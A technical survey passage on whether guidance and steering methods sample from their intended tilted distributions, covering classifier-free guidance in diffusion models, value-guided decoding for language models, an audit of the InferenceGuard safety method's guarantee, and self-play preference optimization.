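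Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, identify the term missing from the guided score. A noisy image could have come from many clean images, and knowing the label changes their probabilities. The missing term is γ − 1 times the gradient of a Rényi divergence, which measures how much the label changes these probabilities. The term pushes samples toward places where the label makes more difference, and without it the samples crowd together. Under suitable assumptions, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as the noise variance, so the guided score is nearly right at low noise, but it is wrong at medium and high noise.

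### What the samplers produce instead

Bradley and Nakkiran solve their example exactly for both samplers. These are the variances of the final samples:

| γ | Named target | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Without guidance, the samplers agree. With it, they give two different distributions, and neither is the target. (The paper says that for large γ the DDPM variance is about twice the target's. Its own formulas give about half, but the slip doesn't affect the theorem.)

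Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, in the limit of small steps, each guided DDPM step equals one DDIM step for the plain conditional distribution, followed by one step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics is a random walk that gradually settles into the distribution whose score it follows, which here is the noisy, tilted one with strength 2γ − 1 instead of γ. One step is too few for the walk to settle, so the sampler never quite reaches any of the distributions it targets. The result doesn't cover DDIM, which is more common in practice. They also leave open why the two samplers give similar images when the theory allows them to differ so much.

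Chidambaram and colleagues study two classes that don't overlap, such as one spread over [1, 2] and the other over [−2, −1]. Every point in the positive class has p(c|x) = 1, so the tilted target is the plain conditional distribution for every γ. But the deterministic sampler drives samples toward 2, the edge farthest from the other class, because the classes do overlap once noise is added. The probability that a sample lands farther from the edge than the guaranteed distance falls exponentially in γ, but that distance shrinks only like 1/√(log γ).

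On the way, the sample overshoots the edge and then comes back. That is risky with a real network, because it was trained on few examples in that region. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, however small the average score error, there are distributions and network errors of that size for which strong guidance leaves almost all samples outside the data. The guidance strength needed grows roughly like √(log log(1/ε)), where ε is the squared error, so even a far more accurate network would allow hardly any more guidance. This is a constructed worst case, and not every small error has this effect, but the result fits the common experience that images break up when guidance is too strong. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest choosing the largest γ at which the path doesn't overshoot and come back.

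The problem also arises with discrete data. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) analyzes models that start with every token hidden and reveal them one by one. With a single token, guidance samples from the tilted distribution exactly, but with two it generally doesn't. Guidance chooses the first token it reveals by tilting that token's own probabilities. The correct method would tilt the probabilities of whole pairs and then sum over the other token, which generally gives a different result because tilting and summing do not commute.

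A general formula came in July 2026. In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) show that the deterministic sampler's output is the named target multiplied by

exp(−½·γ(γ − 1)·∫ g(s)²·‖∇log p_s(X_s|c) − ∇log p_s(X_s)‖² ds)

and rescaled, where X_s is the path that ends at the image in question and g sets the rate at which noise enters. An image loses probability if its path runs through regions where the conditional and unconditional scores disagree. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example at γ = 3, the integral is x²/3 and the whole factor is exp(−x²). Multiplying the target by this factor reduces its variance from 0.5 to 0.25, the DDIM value in the table. The formula is exact but hard to use on images, since it requires the entire path behind each one.

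### A worked case with two clusters

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (November 2026), Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues give a closed form that needs no path, for a conditional distribution with separate clusters. They assume that the unconditional network is too crude to represent the clusters and models them as one Gaussian. A one-dimensional example has ½N(−3, 1) + ½N(3, 1) as the conditional distribution, N(0, 1) as the unconditional one, and γ = 3.

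The target comes first. For positive x, only the cluster at 3 matters, so up to a constant the logarithm of the target is

−(3/2)(x − 3)² + x² = −½(x − 9)² + constant.

On the positive side, the target is therefore very close to N(9, 1), with a median of 9.

For the guided samples, the closed form can be read as a rule for where each starting noise value z ends up. Deterministic paths in one dimension can't cross, so the sampler keeps the starting values in order. It sends z to the x that satisfies

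F(x) = Φ(z/√3),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and F is that of ½N(−9, 3) + ½N(9, 3), the two clusters with their means and variances multiplied by γ. Positive samples come from positive z, so their median comes from the 75th percentile of the starting noise, z ≈ 0.674. Then Φ(0.674/√3) ≈ 0.652, and F(x) reaches 0.652 at x ≈ 8.11.

The guided median is 8.1, while the target's is 9. The distributions also differ in shape, with about 29% of the positive guided samples falling below 7.36, compared with 5% of the target. The guided samples here are too spread out, whereas those in Bradley and Nakkiran's example were too tightly packed, so the error does not always go in the same direction.

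Both medians are far from the data. The positive cluster is centered on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical guided sample lies five standard deviations from its center. With an exact sampler, the median would be six standard deviations away.

This depends on the unconditional network being crude. In a true unconditional distribution, the conditional images make up a share p(c), so the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) can't exceed 1/p(c), and tilting would only favor the conditional images that most clearly belong to the class. In the worked case, the ratio grows without limit. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that their assumption is closer to practice because unconditional networks produce much worse images than conditional ones.

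Their theorem also predicts that guidance concentrates samples, up to a limit, around the image the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero. To test this, they chose prompts for which the FLUX-Klein-9B image model splits almost evenly between two outcomes without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. Starting from exact zeros badly distorted the pictures for some prompts and models, so they approximated the zero-noise image by removing only the coarse structure from ordinary noise. As γ rose, the outcome seen in the zero-noise image became more common, but some variety remained.

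### Samplers that correct the error

Sequential Monte Carlo methods can correct the samples produced by a wrong guided score without changing the score itself. They run many samples, called particles, in parallel and weight each one to correct for the mismatch between the guided process and the target. From time to time, they copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights. These methods are exact in the limit of infinitely many particles. Later papers usually compare against the version in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025).

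Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors*, tested this with 256 particles on a 256-dimensional problem whose exact answer is known. Without copying and dropping particles, the weights became so uneven that only one to three particles effectively counted. Copying and dropping at every step cut the error in the mean from 7.6 to 3.7 but left many near-duplicates. Their own method adds a force between the particles that removes most of the need for weights, and its error was 0.84. Memory limits the number of particles for large image models, and their inpainting test used 16. They note that with so few particles, researchers often interpret the weighting and copying as a local form of best-of-N search.

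Moufad and colleagues found that the guided score is nearly correct at low noise, and they base their sampler on this. It draws an image without guidance, then repeatedly adds a moderate amount of noise and removes it with guidance. Infinitely many rounds would give the tilted distribution if the score were exact. Because the sampler uses the guided score instead, the added noise has to be small for the limit to be close to that distribution.

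They use two rounds for images, which is too few for that theorem to guarantee much. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, the conditional variance is 1 and the target variance is 0.5. With added noise of variance 0.2, the procedure's variance would eventually settle at 0.47, close to the target, but after two rounds it is still 0.73. With added noise of variance 2, it reaches 0.36 after two rounds, close to its limit of 0.35, but that limit is well below the target. On real images, more than two rounds made the scores worse, because a fixed computing budget leaves fewer denoising steps for each round.

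The largest reported gains come from Gleich and Schmidler (2026), in *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They start from an unconditional model and a classifier that works only on clean images. Earlier methods of this type apply the classifier to the network's average prediction of the clean image, which at high noise may be a blur of several different pictures. Gleich and Schmidler instead finish the denoising several times from the same noisy image and average the classifier's probabilities. The multilevel technique reduces the computation this takes by doing most of the runs with a few coarse steps and correcting them with fewer, finer runs.

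On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 95.6% of outputs belonged to the requested class, compared with 77.1% for the best heuristic. On six classes from the larger ImageNet, the figures were 58.3% and 20.2%. However, the target in these tests was the plain conditional distribution (γ = 1), so they don't show whether sampling the sharpened target correctly has any benefit. Gleich and Schmidler could not reproduce the heuristic's published accuracy from its code, so they compared against the lower figure they obtained.

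The ImageNet result changes when both methods get the same computing time. The heuristic could then make four to eight attempts, and at least one succeeded 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 61.3% for the corrected sampler. The corrected sampler was still ahead on two of the six classes, hamsters and tandem bicycles, where the heuristic's single attempts succeeded least often. Accuracy is also a weak test of a sampler, since one that returned the same correct image every time would score 100%.

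### Heuristics that drop the target

Other researchers have changed guidance to get better images without asking what distribution results. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) uses guidance only within a middle range of noise levels. The theory partly explains why this helps, since the guided score is most wrong at high noise, where this method uses no guidance. The resulting images still aren't samples from the tilted distribution.

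Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, explain why unguided images are poor. Training penalizes a network heavily for missing any part of the data, so a network of limited size spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken images. The unconditional network has a harder task and spreads even more widely. Guidance moves the sample away from the unconditional network's predictions, and therefore also away from the conditional network's mistakes.

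If so, the unconditional network is needed only because it is worse than the conditional one. Autoguidance replaces it with a smaller, less trained version of the conditional network that receives the same label. The effect of autoguidance comes entirely from network error, because two perfect networks would produce identical scores and guidance would change nothing at any strength.

Karras and colleagues tested autoguidance in 2024 on 512-pixel ImageNet images, and Moufad and colleagues tested their Gibbs-like sampler on the same task in 2025. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, with lower values being better.

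| Method | Small model, 2024 | Small model, 2025 | Large model, 2024 | Large model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | – | 1.91 | – |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Guidance in a limited interval | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Gibbs-like sampler | – | 1.78 | – | 1.48 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | – | 1.25 | – |

The Gibbs-like sampler scores about the same as the interval heuristic, even though only the sampler aims at the tilted distribution. Autoguidance scores best, but nobody compared it directly with the Gibbs-like sampler. The 2024 tests also tuned the network's weight averaging separately for each method, while the 2025 tests used one setting throughout, so small differences between the columns mean little.

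A further experiment supports the explanation based on network error. Karras and colleagues damaged a good network by randomly switching off 5% of its units, which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. They then guided it with a copy damaged twice as much, whose FID was 15.00, and this lowered the FID to 2.55. Guidance didn't help when the two copies had different kinds of damage, so the weaker network has to make the same sort of mistakes as the stronger one, only larger.

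### Is the target worth reaching?

FID measures the distance to real images, so a perfect sampler of a sharpened distribution would do badly on it. With perfect networks, the best setting would be γ = 1, which reproduces the data. In the 2024 tests, the best setting for classifier-free guidance was 1.4 for the small model and 1.2 for the large one. Guidance must therefore be compensating for something, and the better network seems to need less guidance. Together with the autoguidance results, this suggests that much of the measured benefit comes from correcting network errors, which the named target does not account for.

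Another possible benefit would not show up in FID. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that people may prefer a sharpened distribution to the real one, for instance when the training images are cluttered web pictures and the user wants a single clear subject. That was the original motivation for guidance, and a correct sampler could still serve it. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a small positive example with handwritten digits. At a tilt chosen so that 95% of samples should show a zero, one of 25 generated digits was an eight, which is about the rate of non-zeros the target implies, and the digits looked as good and as varied as real ones. This is only a visual check on very simple images, but it shows that a tilted target needn't lead to distorted or repetitive samples.

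For ordinary image generation, then, γ is more useful as an adjustable setting than as the definition of a target. Users adjust it until the pictures look right, and the best value depends on the network, the sampler and the measure of quality. Some papers now acknowledge this. *REPA-G* (2026), which steers a model with features from an example image, states in an appendix that classifier guidance does not exactly target the tilted distribution. It gives two assumptions under which its method would do so, describes them as "supplementary grounding", and adds that the method doesn't strictly require exact sampling.

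Sampling from the target distribution matters more when the tilt comes from observed data and the way they were measured, and so can't be adjusted for looks. This is the case in inpainting, where the model fills in a missing part of a picture, and in the protein task that Kalaivanan and colleagues also tested, where it infers a structure from partial measurements. In these tasks, a sampler that misses the target can return a convincing image or structure while misstating how likely the alternatives are.

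## Can token-by-token steering reach the target it is proved to reach?

Token-by-token steering of a language model can sample exactly from the tilted distribution, which guidance in diffusion models generally cannot do even with perfect networks. This requires the right value function, which gives each partial response a number measuring how good its completions will be. Nobody can compute that function for long text, so practical methods use substitutes, and several popular ones would produce the wrong distribution even if a network learned them perfectly.

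### The right weight for each token

Let s be the part of a response written so far. To find how often π* begins a response with s, add up its probabilities over all the responses that start that way:

π*(s) = π_ref(s)·E[exp(r/β) | s] / Z.

The average runs over the ways the reference policy might complete s. The probability of a next token t is then π*(st)/π*(s), where st is s with t added. Factors that are the same for every t drop out, which leaves

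π*(t | s) ∝ π_ref(t | s)·exp(V(st)/β), where V(s) = β·log E[exp(r/β) | s].

This V is the value function from the comparison of DPO and RLHF, often called the soft value. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the result as a theorem, which they credit to earlier work, for any problem in which each action has only one possible outcome. Text generation qualifies because adding a given token to a text can produce only one new text. A sampler that reweights every token this way therefore samples exactly from π*.

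Token-by-token steering can also take far less computation than working with whole responses. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares it with rejection sampling, an exact but slow method that draws whole responses and keeps only some of them. If π* makes every token of some 200-token response twice as likely as the reference policy does, rejection sampling needs on the order of 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, draws. With the exact value function, a token-by-token sampler needs only a few draws per token.

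The hard part is computing the value function, which Rohatgi and colleagues note is typically intractable. In *COLLAB*, Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) present a method that switches between several models during generation. They express the ideal policy in terms of optimal values but acknowledge that these are "unavailable in practice".

### Which completions should count?

Suppose that every response has two tokens and that the reference policy produces aa, ab, ba and bb equally often. Let β = 1, and let exp(r) be 1, 9, 4 and 4, respectively. The ideal policy gives the four responses probabilities of 1/18, 9/18, 4/18 and 4/18, so 56% of its responses start with a. Steering each token by the soft value gives the same figure, because exp(r) averages 5 after a and 4 after b.

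Two methods from 2024, controlled decoding (CD) and value augmented sampling (VAS), use the reference policy's mean reward as the value. The mean is log 3 ≈ 1.10 after a and log 4 ≈ 1.39 after b. Exponentiating these values gives weights of 3 and 4, so the sampler starts with a only 43% of the time, which reverses the target's preference for a. The mean reward is calculated as if the reference policy chose the second token, which would make starting with a risky. But the sampler steers that token too, and it picks b after a 90% of the time.

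The error grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy starts with *a* 99.9% of the time, while steering by mean reward does so 5% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of both methods. Their method, Q♯, learns the whole distribution of rewards that the reference policy earns from a given prefix, which determines the soft value for any β. Their convergence theorem requires only that the function they learn be realizable. When answers are either right or wrong, the distribution reduces to the probability p of a right answer. The correct weight for a token is then 1 + p·(e^(1/β) − 1), whereas using the mean reward gives e^(p/β). At β = 0.1, a token that leaves a 1% chance of success should get 221 times the weight of one that leaves none, but using the mean reward gives it 1.1 times the weight.

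Both formulas rank the tokens in the same order, which may explain why Q♯ and CD both reached close to 100% accuracy on the star-graph task. In this task, a model has to find the path from the center of a star with d arms to a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches it to guess the first step, so it succeeds with probability 1/d. DPO and the reinforcement learning methods tested stayed at 1/d or below. On GSM8K, Q♯ did beat CD and VAS, with higher accuracy at a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy.

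Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to CD for a different reason. They argue that a value function should not depend on the reference policy, since that is the policy one is trying to improve. In their counterexample, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. CD values the first at 0 and the second at 4, although only the first can lead to the best response. Their method, FaRMA, values a prefix by the reward of its best completion. They prove that, with infinite data and a sufficiently expressive network, a prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix.

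That theorem is about ranking prefixes, and the tilted distribution does not always give the same ranking. In the counterexample, the soft value of the first prefix is 5.3 at β = 1, so the ideal policy ranks the prefixes as FaRMA does. Above β ≈ 3, this value drops below 4, and the ideal policy ranks them as CD does.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, point out that CD and similar methods learn values only from the reference policy's samples, so their estimates may be poor on the text that steering produces. The criticism is sound, and Zhou and colleagues make it too. In Q♯'s training, the steered policy writes the first part of each response and the reference policy finishes it, which widens the data but leaves the target unchanged. Liu and colleagues let the steered policy write the whole response from the second round of training onward. They define the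 optimal value as the mean reward under π*, which leaves out the KL penalty for steering the remaining tokens. In the two-token example, that value is 1.98 after token a. Choosing the second token with probabilities 10% and 90% instead of the reference policy's 50% and 50% incurs a penalty of 0.37, and subtracting it gives the soft value, 1.61.

| Value given to a prefix | Value of a | Starts with a | Average reward | J |
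|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward under the reference policy (CD, VAS) | 1.10 | 43% | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| Soft value (Zhou and colleagues) | 1.61 | 56% | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Mean reward under π* (Liu and colleagues) | 1.98 | 64% | 1.77 | 1.49 |
| Best completion (Rashid and colleagues) | 2.20 | 69% | 1.80 | 1.46 |

The first and last rows are the limits of the soft value as β goes to infinity and to zero, respectively. Neither limit is safe to use for long text. If the best completion has probability 10⁻⁶⁰ and β = 0.1, it should count for no more than one that is certain to occur but has a reward 13.8 points lower.

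The table also shows why average reward is a misleading test of these methods. Steering by best completion gets the most reward here but has the lowest J, because it moves further from the reference policy than the objective allows. Rashid and colleagues mainly compare average reward and win rates. On 100 posts to summarize, FaRMA's average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.15 for CD, 0.98 without guidance, and 2.05 to 2.08 for policies trained with RLHF or DPO, with standard errors of 0.14 to 0.19. This is a good result for a method that doesn't change the model's weights, but it doesn't show that the samples come from π*.

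FaRMA is also fast, because its network scores every possible next token in one pass. It took 5 minutes for the summaries, while CD took 29. But this design also makes the assumption of infinite data matter. During training, the target for a prefix is the highest score among all possible next tokens, most of which never follow that prefix in the data. Taking the maximum favors tokens whose scores are overestimated, much as a large N does in best-of-N sampling.

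Liu and colleagues compare reward at matched KL divergence, which is the right test for the stated objective, and report that their method beats earlier ones. They also report a 77.52% win rate in multi-turn dialogue, judged by GPT-4, against the reference policy without steering. Because the opponent was unsteered, that figure doesn't test the choice of value function. They argue that repeated rounds bring the values closer to the optimum, but acknowledge that the argument is informal.

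### Scoring half-finished text with a reward model

The easiest substitute for the value function is an ordinary reward model applied to the unfinished text. Reward models learn from comparisons between finished responses, and these comparisons do not determine a score for a partial response. In the two-token example, the rewards of all four strings do not let us predict what a reward model would output for the token *a* alone.

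Training on partial responses does not necessarily solve this. The PARGS method cuts both responses in each comparison to the same length and assumes that the preferred response also has the better opening. Rashid and colleagues give a counterexample with three comparisons. The best response beats a second one, and the second beats two bad responses that have the same opening as the best one. After the cut, the best response's opening wins one comparison and loses two, so PARGS gives it a one-in-three chance of being better than the second response's opening.

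Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, make a more careful case for using the reward model directly. Their method, CARDS, generates a response in segments, ending each one where the model becomes unsure of the next token, which tends to happen when a new idea begins. They assume that the reward model's score approximates the reference policy's mean reward at these points, though not in the middle of a phrase.

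The derivation has an extra step that the assumption doesn't cover. An appendix gives the exact rule for choosing a segment, which correctly averages exp(r/β) over the possible completions. It then replaces that average with exp(V/β), citing a property of the soft value, but the main text defines V as the mean reward. The method therefore replaces the soft value with the mean reward, and then replaces the mean reward with the reward model's score. In the two-token example, the first replacement alone changes 56% to 43%.

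The evidence for the assumption is that scores at the method's cut points correlate better with the finished response's score than scores at fixed intervals do. This supports the choice of where to cut, but it is weaker support for using a prefix's score as its value, because correlation ignores scale and the sampler exponentiates the score. A direct test would complete each prefix many times and compare the average reward with the prefix's score.

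The acceptance rule adds another approximation. CARDS keeps every segment that scores above a rising threshold, and keeps a lower-scoring one with probability exp((score − threshold)/β). Exact rejection sampling would compare each score with the highest possible score. CARDS gives all segments above the threshold the same weight, so even a perfect value function would not make it sample from π*. At the β of 0.7 that Li and colleagues use, the rule accepts a segment one point below the threshold 24% of the time, although they write that it ensures rewards no lower than the threshold. With Llama 7B, the average reward was 8.30, below the final threshold of 8.5.

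CARDS did well in practice. It generated 100 responses from Llama 7B in 76 minutes, compared with 235 for best-of-20, and its average reward was higher (8.30 versus 7.65). With Mistral 7B the reward gap was much larger (12.49 versus 7.61), but GPT-4's ratings on a ten-point scale rose only from 7.45 to 7.65. The same reward model guided the generation and scored the responses, so much of the gain in reward may be specific to that model.

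Another test gives some reason to doubt that CARDS samples broadly from a tilted distribution. Rashid and colleagues drew ten responses to each dialogue prompt and measured their overlap on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.86 with CARDS and 0.29 without guidance. This result is only suggestive, because a small β could also make responses this similar and the test used a competitor's settings.

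Most guided samplers also evaluate only the k tokens most likely under the reference policy, since each value may require a separate pass through a network. Liu and colleagues give a version that assigns the remaining tokens the value of the text so far. In the earlier example, the three responses have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. If each response is a single token, the ideal policy picks the third 34% of the time. With k = 2 and exact values for the first two, Liu and colleagues' version picks it 13% of the time, and a sampler that discards the remaining tokens never picks it.

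### How small errors add up

Even a close approximation to the right value function can fail over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a language with three tokens, a, b and c, where the reference policy picks each equally often and only responses without c are acceptable. The ideal policy picks a and b with equal probability. Suppose the estimated value is exactly right after b and 10% too high after a, measured on the scale of exp(V/β). The sampler then picks a 52.4% of the time. In a response of 10,000 tokens, it writes about 5,240 a's where the ideal policy would write about 5,000. That is nearly five standard deviations too many, so the two distributions barely overlap.

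This failure is harmless because every response still avoids c, but the one in the other example is worse. Each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and β is 1 divided by the response length. The ideal policy writes a 1 about 73% of the time. If the estimated value lags one token behind, it is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it is the same for both candidate tokens. The sampler therefore reproduces the reference policy, which writes a 1 half the time, and J falls from 0.62 to 0.50.

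This buildup comes from values that are inconsistent with each other, not from inaccuracy alone. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the estimate is the exact value function for some other reward, the sampler's error does not grow with length. But estimates learned separately at each prefix will usually be somewhat inconsistent.

Their remedy, VGB, lets the sampler delete tokens. At each step it either adds a token, weighted by the token's reference probability times the estimated value of the longer text, or deletes the last one, weighted by the estimated value of the current text. In the two-token example with mean-reward values, the weights after a are 5 for continuing and 3 for deleting. After b, both are 4. The sampler is therefore more likely to delete b than a, which counteracts its initial bias toward b. If it stopped at the first complete string, that string would have a 48% chance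 of starting with a. In the long run, 56% of the complete strings it visits start with a, exactly as under π*.

This works because the values at unfinished strings cancel out of the long-run distribution over finished ones. They affect only how long the walk takes, and Rohatgi and colleagues bound that time for a broad class of errors. In their experiments, on tasks including balanced-bracket strings and Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution better than samplers that never go back. The reward of a finished response still has to be correct, so VGB would not help with a reward model that overrates a finished answer.

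### An audit of "almost surely safe"

One of the strongest safety claims in this literature is that a language model guided by InferenceGuard, a method from 2025, will generate safe responses "almost surely", which in probability theory means with probability one. The claim rests on two theorems about an ideal policy, but the program InferenceGuard's developers ran is a beam search.

InferenceGuard's guarantee uses a cost model, a network that scores how harmful a text is, and a budget, which was 10 in the experiments. A response is defined as safe if its cumulative cost stays within the budget. Many earlier methods limit only the average cost, so they can allow a few very harmful responses if most are harmless. InferenceGuard's constraint applies to every response the policy could produce.

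To enforce it, the developers add a safety state to the text so far. The state starts at the budget, and each new token's cost comes out of it. A finished response with some budget left pays its task cost, which is minus its reward. A response that has used up the budget pays a penalty n instead. (The developers say that the state can only decrease. Their cost model reports negative average costs for some policies, so harmless text could refill the budget unless the code prevents it.)

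The first theorem establishes that this decision problem has an optimal policy for any finite n, that the optimal costs converge as n grows, and that the policy can work from the model's internal activations instead of the raw text. According to the appendix, the policy is optimal only among policies that work from those activations.

The second theorem contains the safety claim. It assumes that some optimal policy has a finite average cost under an infinite penalty, and concludes that this policy breaks the budget with probability zero. This is correct, because any chance of an unsafe response would make the average cost infinite, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. For text, the penalty doesn't have to be infinite. The policy chooses every token and nothing else is random, so once the penalty n exceeds the cost of the best safe response, an optimal policy gains nothing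 by producing an unsafe one.

The theorem also puts no KL penalty on the policy. Its optimal policy would return the highest-reward text of all possible texts that the cost model accepts. Given the best-of-N results on strong selection with imperfect scorers, both networks could well score that text wrongly. Searching only text that the reference policy is likely to write is probably better than the theorem's optimum, but it has no guarantee.

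The search works on blocks of 32 tokens. It samples 128 continuations from the language model, keeps the best quarter by score, and repeats. If no continuation looks safe, it tries one more round, avoiding tokens from the failed attempts. If that fails too, it continues with the candidates it has. It has no fallback such as a refusal, so it can return a response that it has scored as unsafe.

In the version with the best safety results, a learned critic of about 0.7 billion weights evaluates unfinished responses. One part predicts whether any budget will be left at the end, and the other predicts the final task cost. The developers train the critic on five responses per prompt from the reference policy. It therefore estimates how likely the reference policy is to stay within the budget, whereas the theorem's value function describes the optimal policy. Liu and colleagues criticize this substitution.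 The search also treats a prefix as safe whenever the critic's predicted probability of staying within the budget is above one half, so a well-calibrated critic would pass prefixes that lead to violations almost half the time.

The developers tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark, using Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The table shows the share of responses within the budget and the average reward.

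| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200 with the safety state | 60.07% | 7.51 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
| Beam search with the safety state | 58.89% | 8.29 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
| Token-by-token search with the cost model (ARGS) | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
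| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

The results on Alpaca are strong, with InferenceGuard tripling the share of safe responses and slightly raising the reward. But about one in eleven Alpaca responses still exceeds the safety budget, so the program falls well short of the theorem's "almost surely". This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers neither the critic nor the search. On Beaver, ordinary beam search with the safety state already makes 97% of responses safe, so much of that model's score comes from its own training and the choice of objective.

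The 100% figure also depends on the cost model. The same network guides the search and afterwards scores the responses for safety, so a harmful response counts as safe if the network assigns it too low a cost. The budget applies to the running total of cost over a response, which favors short responses as well as harmless ones. The developers note that ARGS mostly produced very short answers to stay within the budget, and its rewards were close to zero. They leave jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

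A much simpler program would satisfy the definition of safety on every prompt. It would run the cost model on the finished response and, if the total exceeded the budget, return a stock refusal known to be within the budget. Its guarantee would hold for the code as run, without a critic, a penalty or an optimal policy. The program would depend just as much on the cost model, and on Alpaca it would replace about 9% of InferenceGuard's responses with refusals.

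## Do online and self-play methods run the algorithm that was proved to converge?

Self-play methods for language models generally do not run the algorithm analyzed in their convergence theorems. The standard theorem applies to the average of all the policies produced over many exact updates, but the experiments keep only the last policy after three to five approximate updates. Papers from 2025 prove convergence for the last policy, but under conditions that nobody has verified for a language model.

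### From a reward to a game

Self-play methods are designed for preferences that no score can represent. Suppose 80% of people prefer response *a* to *b*, 80% prefer *b* to *c*, and 60% prefer *c* to *a*. A score fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks *a* first because *a* wins most often overall. With a small β, the tilted policy then outputs *a* almost every time, even though most people prefer *c* to *a*.

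The alternative treats alignment as a game between two policies, in which each policy's payoff is the share of comparisons its responses win. A Nash policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time. Here the Nash policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7, and each response wins exactly half its comparisons against that policy.

Self-play looks for this policy by repeatedly improving the current policy against itself. Write P(y ≻ π_t) for the probability that response y beats a draw from the current policy π_t. The update is

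π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

This is the tilted distribution again, with the current policy as the reference, the win rate as the reward and the step size η in place of 1/β.

The standard theorem bounds the duality gap, which is the win rate of a policy's strongest opponent minus the policy's own win rate against that opponent. The gap is zero for a Nash policy. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adapts a 1999 result to show that if every update is exact and η is of order 1/√T, the uniform mixture of all T policies has a duality gap of order 1/√T. Sampling from the mixture means picking one of the T policies at random and drawing a response from it.

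The proof applies to the mixture of all the policies in the sequence, not to any single policy. Each policy wins half the time against itself, and the update's "no-regret" property means that no fixed opponent can have an average win rate much above half against the whole sequence. This average is the opponent's win rate against the mixture, so no opponent beats the mixture by much.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the duality gap after T rounds by 4√(D/T), where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. D is at least the logarithm of the number of possible responses, or about 2,300 for the 10^1000 responses in the earlier example. The duality gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until T passes about 37,000 rounds. Even if we consider only opponents within a KL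 divergence of 20 from the starting policy, T must pass 320 rounds.

### Why the last policy is different

In the cyclic example, every exact update moves the policy further from the Nash policy. The policies circle outward, although their average approaches the Nash policy. Each update changes KL(π*‖π_t), where π* is now the Nash policy, by log Z_t − η/2. The average win rate of π_t against itself is one half, so log Z_t is at least η/2 by Jensen's inequality, with equality only if all the responses tie against π_t.

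Wu and colleagues use η = 1,000 in their experiments. With that value and equal starting probabilities, the first two exact updates each produce a policy that almost always gives a, and the third produces one that almost always gives c. This third policy loses to b 80% of the time. The uniform mixture of the starting policy and these three loses at most 53% of the time to any opponent.

The method in that paper is called SPPO. Its theorem and its experiments differ in several ways.

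| Component | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy returned | Uniform mixture of all T policies | Last policy |
| Number of rounds | T, with the gap shrinking as 1/√T | 3 |
| Step size η | Of order 1/√T | 1,000 |
| Update | Exact | One pass over about 20,000 prompts |
| Win rate against π_t | Exact | Average over 5 samples, from a judge with 0.4 billion weights |
| Responses used | Drawn from π_t | Best and worst of the 5 |
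| log Z_t | Exact | Replaced by η/2 |

The last row changes the target itself. Since log Z_t is larger than η/2 unless all responses tie, the target probabilities add up to more than one, and no policy can match them. Wu and colleagues justify η/2 by assuming every comparison is a coin flip and the number of samples goes to infinity. They also show that when the responses have a clear order, log Z_t is close to η, which is about 500 more than the constant they use.

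They correctly point out that the constant doesn't have to be exact. If the responses are sampled from the current policy, adding the same number to every target doesn't change the average gradient at the start of a round. But this no longer holds when training uses only the best and worst of five responses.

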